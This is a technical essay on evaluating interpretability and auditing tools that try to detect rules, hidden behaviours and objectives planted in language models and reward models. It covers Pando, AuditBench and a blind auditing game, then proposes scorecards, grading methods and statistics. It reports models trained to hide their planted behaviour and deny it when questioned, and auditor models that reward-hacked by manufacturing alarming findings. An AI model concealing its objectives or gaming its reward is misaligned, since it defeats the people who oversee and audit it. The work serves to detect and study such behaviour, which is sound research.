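An investigator who finds a planted rule with a white-box tool might have found it just as easily without one. The tool might also report rules in models that have none. To measure what a tool contributes, evaluators have to compare investigators who use it with investigators who don't, and also run it on models without the planted rule.

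### Would asking the model have been enough?

Zhong and colleagues designed Pando, a set of 720 language models with planted decision trees, to control for a problem they call the elicitation confounder. If a model describes its own rule when asked, a white-box tool that recovers the same rule adds nothing. They therefore controlled how much the models' explanations would reveal. Some models followed each answer with a true explanation, such as "yes, because logging = Off". Others gave no explanation, and the rest gave a confident explanation that named only fields their decision tree didn't use. They trained 20 models for each combination of explanation type, tree depth and scenario (buying a car, choosing a film or breaking a safety policy).

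The investigator, GPT-5.1, saw ten inputs with the planted model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool on those inputs, and wrote down a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 other inputs. Accuracy is the share of these predictions that matched the planted model's answers. A second measure, field F1, shows whether the written rule names the right inputs:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

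If a tree uses four fields and the investigator names three, two of them correctly, precision is 67%, recall is 50% and F1 is 57%.

The table gives average percentages. Gradient attribution measures how strongly a small change in each field would push the model towards "yes" or "no". Relevance patching refines this method. In the "model's own explanation" row, the investigator saw how the model continued after "yes, because" or "no, because".

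| What the investigator had besides the examples | Accuracy, no explanations | Accuracy, true explanations | Accuracy, false explanations | Field F1, no explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
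| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Tree search (a program, no language model) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 |

When the models gave no explanations, relevance patching added 4.7 points of accuracy and 16.8 points of field F1 over the examples alone. The sparse autoencoder and the logit lens added almost nothing. True explanations helped the investigator more than any white-box tool did. With false explanations, the investigator did slightly worse than with none. However, investigators with a white-box tool never saw the explanations, so these figures don't show whether relevance patching would add anything to a true explanation.

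The tree search in the last row uses only the ten examples, but it considers only decision trees, which is the rule's true form, and takes a vote among the trees that fit. It beat GPT-5.1 with the same examples by 2.1 points when there were no explanations, and it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching when the explanations were false. So some of the gain from relevance patching may make up for weak reasoning about the examples. Relevance patching has a more convincing lead in naming the right fields, where it beat the tree search by 10.4 points without explanations and by 4.9 with false ones.

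Naming the right fields didn't always help with prediction. For trees of depth four, field F1 was 57% with relevance patching and 34% with examples alone, yet prediction accuracy was only 61% and 57%. Such a tree has 16 end points, each with its own answer, and ten examples can reach at most ten of them. A tool's advantage also depends on how many examples the investigator gets. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching led by about ten points.

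Zhong and colleagues also had an AI research agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the investigator. The best version reached 82.7% accuracy on the car models, up from 80.7% with relevance patching. That gain is within the margin of error, and the best version used no new kind of internal signal.

### A limit on what internal access can add

Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much a tool can help an investigator who makes perfect use of the evidence. Let D be the examples, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Then

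gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The quantity I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already knows D, V and X. It is measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss contains 0.69 nats.

The proof compares the investigator's probability of "yes" before seeing W, p, with the probability after, p′. Seeing W can't raise the accuracy of the best guess by more than the distance between p and p′. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, bounds the average distance in terms of the amount of information in W.

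If the tool's output reveals nothing new about the answer, the gain is therefore zero. But a gain of five percentage points requires a minimum of only 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats, less than 1% of the information in a fair coin toss, so the bound is little help in predicting how large the gain will be.

It also doesn't apply to real investigators, who don't make full use of the information they have. If a tool simply ran the tree search and gave GPT-5.1 the result, accuracy would probably rise, even though the result contains no information beyond the examples. So a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that a tool found new information inside the model.

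### What each tool reads

To find out why most of the tools failed, Zhong and colleagues turned each tool's output on 80 car models into an importance score for each field. They then measured how much of the variation in these scores depended on which field was being scored, and how much more depended on whether the model's rule used that field.

| Tool | Variation explained by which field it is | Additional variation explained by whether the rule uses it |
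|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, raw activations | 10.2% | 2.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder, weighted by gradients | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored. If "brand" gets a high score in every model, the score can't show which models use the brand to decide. A reward model tool would have the same fault if it highlighted the first word of a response whether or not the model gave a bonus for "Sure".

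This analysis covers only five fields with two possible values each, and its results depend on how the researchers converted each output into a score. For the logit lens, they used the average score it gave to the field's name. A different conversion might have recovered more.

### Does failure in an easy test settle the matter?

Zhong and colleagues argue from easy tests to harder ones, which assumes that their test is easier in every way that affects the tool's performance. That assumption may be false, because fine-tuning damaged the models' other abilities. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models, the logit lens tended to improve most where the damage had shrunk most.

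One of those models shows how this can happen. Its rule depends on brand, seating capacity and price, and it rejects most BMWs. For both the original and the retrained model, the investigator received the same ten examples, along with that model's 50 most prominent words in each layer according to the logit lens. For six rejected BMWs, "BMW" reached the top ten 13 times in the original model and 64 times in the retrained one. The investigator wrote a rule about price alone in four of five runs with the original model's words, and a rule combining brand and price in four of five runs with the retrained model's words. Its average accuracy rose from 56% to 76%.

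Wang and colleagues picked this model as an illustration, so it shows that the logit lens can fail on a simple rule because the model is damaged, but not how often this happens. They found no clear link between damage and the sparse autoencoder's results, so the original argument is stronger for that tool. For relevance patching, the link with chat quality was in the opposite direction, but it wasn't significant after correcting for testing nine tools.

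Zhong and colleagues had tried mixing general text into the training and found no benefit. But that doesn't rule out damage as a cause, because the mixed models were more damaged than the unmixed ones. Wang and colleagues tested a few of the models trained with web text and found chat scores of about 4.7, compared with 6.4 to 6.7 for unmixed models of the same depths and 7.5 for the original Gemma model.

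Results also vary by chance. When Wang and colleagues ran the investigator with relevance patching five times on another depth-three model, it reported a different rule almost every time, with accuracies from 47% to 87%. A single run on a single model therefore shows very little, but averages over hundreds of models smooth out this variation.

### AuditBench and the budget problem

In AuditBench, the investigator can hold whole conversations with the model, whereas Pando's investigator couldn't choose its own questions. Sheshadri and colleagues gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery, inventing citations or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or synthetic documents, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The harder method, KTO, also penalised confessions directly.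 The combinations of behaviour, planting method and training method gave 56 models.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools raised this rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They were black-box tools in which a helper model writes many different prompts, runs them all and returns the answers. The same techniques made no difference without a helper model, when the investigator had to write its own prompts.

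White-box tools helped only on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and trained not to confess by the easier method. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

Whether internal access appears to help can depend on the choice of baseline. In one case, a model trained on documents was sceptical about AI regulation. The investigator noticed this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which gives internal access, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools that used helper models.

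Even this comparison somewhat favors tools that run dozens of prompts per call, because tool outputs didn't count towards the investigator's 25,000-token limit. Such a tool gives the investigator far more samples of the model's behavior than chat does, which may account for some of its advantage.

AuditBench also includes a tool that creates false leads. Honesty steering is meant to make a model more truthful by adding a direction to its activations. Steered models often reported problems they didn't have, and the investigator pursued these instead of the real behaviour. The investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%, well below its rate with chat alone.

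The scoring counts only successes, so the investigator isn't penalized for wrong predictions among its ten. Sheshadri and colleagues also left Llama's existing quirks in place, so an investigator can report a real problem and get no credit, and success rates alone can't distinguish such a report from a false alarm.

### The blind auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which human teams examined a model without knowing what was wrong with it. The model's hidden objective was to exploit supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or quote a country's population. Three of the four teams found the objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the game and rebuild the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

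The objective was in a language model, so this was not a test of reward model interpretability. The model had learned from synthetic documents that reward models have 52 odd preferences, and further training taught it to cater to them and to hide that it was doing so. The teams had to work out the language model's objective. In the replication, no reward model with these preferences existed, and a language model judge counted how many of the supposed biases each response exploited.

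The game is good evidence that people can find a planted objective without being told what to look for. It involved only four teams, so it provides little evidence of how much any one tool helped. The sparse autoencoder in the original audit was also trained on the synthetic documents, an advantage that investigators of an ordinary model may not have.

The replication used a standard sparse autoencoder instead. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the model's answers, one was also active wherever the model exploited a bias, including when it recommended a film or added needless decimal places. By contrast, two black-box techniques that had sometimes exposed the original model almost never exposed this one.

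The researchers already knew the biases when they examined the feature. In the original Llama model, it responds mainly to chemistry terms and other technical material, so a team without that knowledge might have ignored it. The researchers say they don't know whether the feature would have helped such a team.

### Tools that explain random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. The analysis had tested very many places without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 tests and a 5% threshold, about 500 will look significant by chance.

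*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. Attribution maps can still look plausible after someone randomises the model's weights, and sparse autoencoders find seemingly meaningful features in untrained networks. A random network, like the resting brain scans that exposed faulty fMRI software, contains nothing for the analysis to find.

The remedy is to run the same analysis on many random networks. If B is their number, the p-value is

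p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks match the real result, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 random networks, p can still be below 0.05, but only if none of them matches.

*The Dead Salmons* applies this test to probes that read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, an older language model. The probes were clearly better than guessing at every layer, but the test couldn't distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies of the model at any layer. A random network scrambles its input but doesn't erase it, so a probe can still detect words such as "awful".

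What the test shows depends on what researchers randomise. In another experiment in the same work, they used Pythia, a small language model, to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The word representations at the model's input explained about 45% of the variation. When the researchers kept these and randomised only the later layers, the figure fell to 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did better than the random ones, so the model had learned something about geography beyond its input representations, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

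Beating a random network is weak evidence that a tool can find a planted rule. A clean reward model is a stricter baseline because it has also learned grammar, politeness and ordinary preferences, and lacks only the rule. A tool that reports "the model rewards politeness" could easily beat the random baseline but fail against the clean one, since the clean model rewards politeness too.

Neither comparison helps when several explanations fit equally well. Suppose components A and B each detect "Sure", and the model adds the bonus if either is active. An explanation that includes only A or only B predicts every ordinary score correctly. To tell these apart from the full explanation, an evaluator can switch on A in a response that doesn't open with "Sure". The bonus appears, which the explanation with only B would not predict. Until someone runs that test, the answer key should accept either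 component.

### Planted cues in image models

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran an early planted-rule test that included clean models. They added a cue, such as a hospital tag, to all the training images of one class, so that a model could classify those images by the cue alone. A model counted as planted if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time. It counted as clean if none of the three cues studied did so more than 10% of the time.

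The researchers then showed images with the tag to both kinds of model and compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A similarity of 1 is a perfect match, and two random images usually score well below 0.1.

| Attribution method | Hand X-rays, planted | Hand X-rays, clean | Dog photos, planted | Dog photos, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
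| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The four methods' maps highlighted the tag nearly as strongly in clean models as in planted ones, and on dog photos the gradient map matched the tag better in the clean model. The methods were probably responding to the tag because it stands out in the picture. Someone who tested only the planted models would miss this and conclude that all four methods work.

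Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a model for use. People who didn't know about possible cues gave planted models a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types tested, which was more doubtful but not a rejection. Among people warned about the cues, only one group rejected the model, with a median rating of 2. That group's tool measured the effect of a concept that somebody had to name in advance.

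*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the cue is unknown, and concludes more optimistically that some may be effective. Both results could be right if explanations of planted and clean models differ in ways that people don't notice.

### Auditors that learned to manufacture findings

False alarms become a bigger problem when the investigator is trained to find things. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other language models. They first had it investigate ordinary models and rewarded it for how concerning its findings looked. In a separate attempt, they planted a hidden behaviour in each target's instructions and gave the auditor an all-or-nothing reward.

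Both rewards failed because the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings, for example by pressing the target for a confession, or to state conclusions they hadn't established.

Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target and reward the better one. This was harder to exploit, but false alarms stayed low only when the training included targets with nothing planted in them. If every target has something wrong with it, an auditor is never penalized for raising an alarm.

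In the best version, half of each training batch taught the auditor when not to raise an alarm. It scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, where the larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0. It had also switched from pushing for confessions to running controlled experiments, in which it varied one scenario at a time and compared the answers.

People who choose and tune interpretability tools by testing only on planted models have an incentive to favour tools that report a lot. Suppose a tool detects 90% of planted rules and raises a false alarm in 20% of clean models. If half the models have a rule, 82% of its alarms are correct, but this falls to 19% if only 5% of the models have one.

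### Five controls to run

| Control | How to run it on the "Sure" model | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline with the same budget | Give a second investigator the same time and computing power, but no internal access | Both find the rule equally often |
| Clean model | Run the tool with the same settings on a model trained without the bonus | The tool reports "Sure" again |
| Random weights or directions | Repeat the analysis on randomised networks, or with random directions in place of the tool's | The random results are as strong |
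| Blind investigator | Give the output to someone who doesn't know the rule or which model has it | Only people who know the rule can see it |
| Positive control at the same site | Look for a rule that is certainly there, in the same layer and at the same token | The tool misses it too |

The budget should include everything the tool does. Patching 64 components on 100 pairs of responses takes at least 6,400 runs of the reward model. The black-box investigator should get the same number of runs to score edited responses, enough to test 32 attributes on 100 responses each, with and without the attribute.

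Blinding should cover the clean model as well. If investigators know that every model they receive contains a planted rule, they will keep looking until they find something. They should receive planted and clean models in random order and be free to answer "no rule".

The positive control matters most when a tool finds nothing. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured how far directions inside OLMo-3-7B-Instruct overlapped with a set of three directions that represent moral content. The measurement used the last token before the model's answer, where refusal is determined. Moral directions, the positive control, should have overlapped strongly but scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions drawn to match the model's activations. A low score at that token therefore can't show that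 a direction is unrelated to morality.

The cause was that activations at this token vary in few directions. A measure called the participation ratio estimates how many:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance along one independent direction. Ten equal variances give a value of 10, while one dominant variance gives a value close to 1. Here the value was 14.7. In a space with that many dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with any set of three directions by about √(3/14.7) = 0.45, which is the same overlap the moral directions had.

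Random directions can also be a misleading baseline. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single dimension accounted for 59% of the variance, so nearly every random direction drawn to match the activations pointed the same way. Their overlap with the moral directions reached 0.92, which hardly any real finding could exceed. Reblitz-Richardson recommends rescaling every dimension to the same variance as the main remedy.

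A reward model's score also comes from a single token, and nobody seems to have checked whether activations there are equally narrow. Before concluding that a model has no bonus for "Sure", an evaluator could plant a strong bonus for another opening in a copy of the model and check whether the tool finds it at the final token.

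## What a scorecard should report

A scorecard should report which rules the evaluators planted, how many models shared each rule, how well a method that uses fewer resources did, and how often the tool reported a rule that wasn't there. Without this information, nobody can judge a result such as finding 60% of planted rules. All of it fits on one page. The scorecard below is for an invented tool, with invented figures.

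| Line | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Rules and planting | Four rules, each in ten reward models: five fine-tuned, five with altered examples mixed into the original training data |
| Evidence of learning | Average learned bonus of 1.05 where the plan was 1.1, and 0.19 where it was 0.2; near misses gained less than 0.05 |
| Excluded models | 6 of 46, all before anyone ran the tool |
| Recovery in 40 planted models | Detects a rule in 30, names its inputs in 27, states it in 24, predicts new scores in 22, removes its effect in 12 |
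| False alarms in 40 clean models | Tool 10, baseline 4 |
| Same-budget baseline | States the rule in 18 of 40 |
| Strength and frequency (tool, baseline) | Strong and common: 10, 10. Strong, coding questions only: 8, 5. Strong but rare: 5, 2. Weak but common: 1, 1 |
| Training method | Fine-tuned: 15 of 20. Mixed into original training: 9 of 20 |
| What the designers knew | They tuned the tool on the strong, common rule; outsiders chose the other three and kept them secret |
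| Cost and access | Six GPU-hours per model for tool and baseline; 400 more to develop the tool; no comparison model needed |
| Ordinary reward models | Right direction of length bias in 4 of 5; editing confirmed 11 of 20 new predictions, against 9 of 20 for the baseline |

The strong rules add 1.1 points and the weak one adds 0.2. The baseline is an investigator with the same budget but no access to the model's internals.

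### Which models and rules count

The invented tool's evaluators trained 46 models and excluded six, for reasons such as "Of course" earning most of the bonus meant for "Sure". The tool succeeded on 24 of the remaining 40. Across all 46 models, its success rate would be 52% if it had failed on all six excluded models and 65% if it had succeeded on all of them. Reporting both figures lets readers see how much the exclusions could matter.

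Excluding models is often reasonable. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed their decision tree on more than 95% of validation examples, so their results apply to models that learned the rule well. Szablewski and colleagues excluded the submarine models whose ordinary answers gave the quirk away, along with the students distilled from them. They also dropped one of their 96 distilled students because its answers were incoherent. Neither team's criteria depended on how well a white-box tool performed, which matters because an evaluator who drops models after seeing the tool's output can produce almost any success rate.

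Researchers should also write the answer key before running the tool. *AllotNet* (2026), which tests a model of humanitarian aid choices on an artificial population, equates writing the key first with blind analysis and pre-registration. It also notes that a planted structure can be provably too weak for any method to recover. The invented tool and the baseline each found the weak rule in only one model of ten. If directly comparing the planted and clean models' scores can't reveal that rule either, readers can learn little about the tool from its failure.

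Reporting results by strength requires versions of the same rule planted at different strengths. Szablewski and colleagues recommend that developers match how often a quirk appears across the models they compare or, at minimum, report the rate. Their more frequent quirks were easier to find, but the quirks also differed in subject, so frequency may not be the reason. They suggest training each quirk at several levels to separate the effect of frequency from that of subject.

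The scorecard line on which rules the designers knew can change the headline result. Ten of the invented tool's 24 successes were on the rule used for tuning. On the three rules kept secret from its designers, the tool succeeded in 14 of 30 models (47%), six more than the baseline's eight.

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of AuditBench's 56 models, including the model sceptical about AI regulation, on which a sparse autoencoder had helped the investigator. They judged tool versions by whether the output was informative about the hidden behaviour, so the autoencoder's result on that model is weaker evidence than the same result on a model they had not used in development.

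### Grading a written rule

Tools and investigators describe rules in their own words, so somebody has to decide which descriptions match the key. The grading instructions in *SciGen-Verifier* (2026), a system for checking scientific images, define two rules as equivalent if they accept and reject the same responses in practice. By the same standard, two descriptions of a reward model's rule are equivalent if they predict the same changes in score. "The first word is 'Sure'" and "the answer begins with 'Sure'" are equivalent, but "the answer has an agreeable opening" is not equivalent to either.

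Graders can be strict or lenient about partial matches. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), a study of confirmation bias in language models, tells its judge to ignore wording but to reject any rule that is broader or narrower than the true one. When the rule was that all the numbers are even, the judge accepted "All three numbers are even" and rejected "At least one number is even".

*BALAR* (2026), which studies how language models ask questions to solve puzzles, is more lenient. Its judge checks whether each of two answers implies the other, and an answer can pass if the implication holds in only one direction. The paper explains that such answers often omit only minor details. This leniency would be risky for reward models. "Something about the opening affects the score" would pass because it follows from the "Sure" rule, although it hardly narrows the search.

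It is more informative to record which parts of a description are right. Suppose the key is "opening with 'Sure' adds 1.1".

| Description | Inputs | Condition | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answers that begin with 'Sure' gain about a point" | Right | Right | Right |
| "Agreeable openings raise the score" | Right | Too broad | Right |
| "'Sure' at the start raises the score on coding questions" | One too many | Too narrow | Right |
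| "Opening with 'Sure' lowers the score" | Right | Right | Wrong |
| "The model likes friendly answers" | Wrong | Wrong | Not applicable |

Only the first description states the rule, but the second and fourth still earn credit for naming the inputs. Direction has its own column because, as the fMRI simulations showed, a method can find a connection and get its direction wrong. If a model has several planted rules, a vague description that partly matches two of them shouldn't count as a match for either. *SciGen-Verifier* forbids combining partial matches in this way.

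An average grade can hide differences between hypotheses. Szablewski and colleagues had a judge rate hypotheses from 1 to 5 for relevance to the quirk. An average of 3 could mean that every hypothesis was half right, or that half were exactly right and the rest were useless. The share of top grades would distinguish the two cases.

Another way to grade a description is to have someone use it to predict new results, as Zhong and colleagues did. The wording then matters less, as long as the inputs include near misses such as "Of course".

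The score for prediction also needs a ceiling, because even a perfect description won't predict every change if the bonus varies between answers. Suppose an evaluator adds "Sure" to half of a set of answers and a neutral opening to the rest. The average changes are 1.1 and 0, and the changes within each group have a standard deviation of 0.5. The rule then accounts for a variance of 0.30 and leaves 0.25 unexplained. Using the formula in *AllotNet*,

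ceiling = 1 − unexplained variance / total variance = 1 − 0.25/0.55 = 0.55

A description that explains 50% of the variation is therefore close to the best possible.

#### Errors by the grader

The grader itself needs testing, and paraphrases alone are too easy a test. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) compares three ways of deciding whether two biological hypotheses describe the same mechanism, using word overlap, similarity of learned representations, or a language model judge. All three methods matched every valid rewording to the original hypothesis, but they gave different estimates of how varied a set of hypotheses was. A grader for reward model rules should therefore also be tested on descriptions that are slightly too broad, slightly too narrow or reversed.

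*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to correct a success rate for known grading errors. The correction uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it accepts) and specificity (the share of incorrect answers it rejects).

true rate = (accepted rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity accepted 24 of the 40 descriptions, the corrected rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50, or 20 models instead of 24.

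The correction adds uncertainty because people have to estimate the judge's error rates from examples. If they checked 50 correct and 50 incorrect descriptions, Lee and colleagues' method would give a 95% interval of about 20% to 77%. With only 80 descriptions from the tool and the baseline, people could grade them all. Language model judges make more sense in studies as large as AuditBench, which involved more than 11,000 investigations.

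A judge that treats the tool and the baseline differently is a more serious problem, because its errors don't cancel. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new system is two percentage points better than the old one but looks 0.25 points worse, because the judge is three points less sensitive to the new system's outputs.

The same thing could happen to the invented tool if its descriptions contained unfamiliar technical terms. Suppose the judge recognised 90% of the baseline's correct descriptions but only 70% of the tool's, and accepted 5% of the incorrect descriptions from each. The expected number of passes would be 17.6 for the tool and 17.3 for the baseline, so a real difference of six models would shrink to 0.3. Rewriting all the descriptions in a standard style and hiding where they came from would reduce this risk.

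### How much evidence 40 models provide

A success rate from a small test should be reported with a confidence interval. The usual formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, assuming the estimate follows a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that such intervals can miss the true value far more often than they should when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points. These intervals also have zero width if a tool succeeds every time.

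The Wilson interval works better. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends it for testing AI agents that operate computers, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that it was among the best methods for yes-or-no results in small tests. For a success rate p in n models, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%

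The 95% Wilson interval for 24 successes in 40 trials is 45% to 74%. For 7 in 10, it is 40% to 89%, so a tool with that result may fail more often than it succeeds. For 10 in 10, it is 72% to 100%.

All these intervals assume that the models are independent, but copies of the same rule are not. The invented tool found the strong, common rule in all ten copies and the weak one in only one. An eleventh copy of either would teach the evaluator very little. The effective number of models is

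effective number = total models / (1 + (copies per rule − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how much more alike two results are when they involve the same rule. The breakdown of 10, 8, 5 and 1 successes gives a correlation of about 0.5, so the effective number of models is 40 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 7.3, and the interval grows from 45–74% to roughly 28–86%. Even this wider interval is probably too narrow, because four rules are too few to estimate the correlation well.

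Training more copies would hardly help. With four rules and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of models cannot exceed eight, however many copies are trained. At the same correlation, 40 models would count as 16 if they covered ten rules with four copies each, and as 40 if each had a different rule. An evaluator who can train 40 models should therefore plant many rules and make only enough copies to compare training methods.

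*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) introduced this kind of correction, called clustered standard errors, to language model evaluation. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, the corrected standard errors can be more than three times as large as the ones researchers usually report.

AuditBench shows that results can depend strongly on the rule. With ordinary chat, the investigator identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Each set of tools had 896 runs, which would give a margin of error of about three percentage points if the runs were independent. If runs on the same behaviour had a correlation of 0.5, the 896 runs would be equivalent to about 28 independent ones, and the margin for predicting performance on new behaviours would be about 18 points. Comparisons between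 tools on the same behaviours can be more precise, because a behaviour that is easy to identify with one tool is often easy with another.

### The gain over the baseline

The tool's lead of 24 to 18 also needs an interval, which the evaluator should calculate from the models where only the tool or only the baseline succeeded. Suppose both succeeded on 14 models, both failed on 12, the tool alone succeeded on ten, and the baseline alone succeeded on four. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as ten to four would occur about 18% of the time. The estimated gain is 15 percentage points, with an interval of about −3 to 33 before allowing for repeated rules. The tool may therefore be better than the baseline, but these results don't establish that.

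An average gain can also come from only a few kinds of rule. The invented tool beats the baseline on the conditional rule and the rare one, but both methods always find the easy rule and almost never find the weak one. Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern. Relevance patching improved prediction by 2.2 percentage points for the simplest trees, about 6.5 for trees of depth two and three, and 3.6 for depth four. The simplest trees left little room for improvement, and the deepest stayed difficult even with the tool.

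Differences between training methods can be larger than differences between tools. AuditBench's tools had an average success rate of 51.3% on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The average was 22.2% on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. On this second group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. A scorecard with only the first group would make many of these tools look useful, so it should report the worst result as well as the average.

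The scorecard should list what the tool requires, such as a comparison model. In Szablewski and colleagues' experiments, having one changed which models looked easy to interpret. For the preference for Italian food, activation oracles did about equally well across training methods without a comparison model, but their results differed greatly between methods when they had one.

A scorecard should list development costs separately from the cost of each audit, since a developer pays them only once. Zhong and colleagues' automated search for a better investigator cost about $600 in API credits and produced a small gain. The search could be worth its cost to someone who audits hundreds of models but not to someone who audits one.

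### What an alarm is worth

The invented tool states the rule in 60% of planted models and raises an alarm in 25% of clean ones. If only 5% of audited models had such a rule, the share of correct alarms would be

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.25) = 0.030 / 0.2675 = 11%

The false alarm rate is uncertain, with an interval of 14% to 40%. The share of alarms that are correct would be 18% at the low end of that interval and 7% at the high end. The baseline finds fewer rules, but it raises alarms in only 10% of clean models, so 19% of its alarms would be correct.

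Some alarms in clean models may describe real preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading open reward models and found that they carry value biases from the language models they were built on. An evaluator should therefore test each alarm by editing some responses. If three of the ten alarms described real preferences, excluding them would raise the share of correct alarms from 11% to about 15%.

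Inherited biases also make the clean models less independent of each other. If all 40 started from the same language model, one inherited preference could cause the same false alarm in many of them. Starting them from several language models would give a better estimate of the false alarm rate.

### Scoring a tool by the decisions it improves

A correct description is useful in practice only if it helps someone make a better decision. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose scoring explanations this way. The evaluator first specifies the decision: the available actions, the unknown fact, how likely each possibility is, and the payoff of each action in each case. For a reward model audit, the actions might be to release the model or retrain it, and the unknown fact is whether the model has a harmful rule.

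They then distinguish three values:

- **Theoretic value:** how much better an ideal decision-maker could do with all the available information than with only the prior probabilities.
- **Human-complementary value:** how much of that improvement people's existing decisions don't already capture.
- **Behavioural value:** how much people's decisions actually improve when they receive the explanation.

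The first value is an upper limit on how much any tool could help, and it can be calculated before a tool is tested. If harmful rules were extremely rare and easy to fix after release, releasing every model would be close to the best policy, and even a perfect tool could add little.

Comparing the values can also show why a tool fails. Guo and colleagues trained two small models, one with toxic comments in its data and one without. A language model, standing in for a human auditor, used one to five sparse autoencoder features to decide which kind of model it was examining. The features improved its accuracy by 0 to 4 percentage points. Three features contained nearly all the information an ideal decision-maker would need, so most of the shortfall came from how the auditor used them.

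In the framework's theory, an explanation computed from a model's input and output gives an ideal decision-maker no new information. It can only help people who don't make full use of the input and output. But an auditor is trying to learn about the model itself, and a white-box tool's output depends on the model's weights as well as on the text, so it could give even an ideal auditor new information.

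Better decisions don't prove that an explanation is accurate either. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced an AI classifier improved people's accuracy by ten percentage points, and highlighting random words improved it by seven. The intervals for the two gains overlap, so much of the benefit may have come from having any highlights at all. If a test of a reward model tool measures people's decisions, it needs the same kind of placebo, such as a report from a different model.

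The results also depend on the values assigned to discoveries and false alarms. Consider 1,000 reward models, 50 of which have a harmful rule. The hypothetical tool would find 30 of the rules and raise about 238 false alarms, while the baseline would find about 22 and raise 95. Each extra rule the tool finds therefore comes with 19 additional false alarms, so the tool is the better choice only if catching a harmful rule is worth investigating that many. If half the models had a harmful rule, each extra discovery would come with only one additional false alarm.

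A single summary number is justified when the decision is fixed. A company that knows roughly how common harmful rules are, how much harm a missed rule does and how long an investigation takes can combine these into an expected loss for each tool. A developer choosing between two versions of the same tool can also use a single measure, with a final check on secret rules. Readers of a published scorecard will weigh missed rules and investigation time differently, so it should report the separate figures and let them do the calculation. The exception is when one tool is at least as good as its rivals for every plausible decision, because these differences then don't affect the choice.

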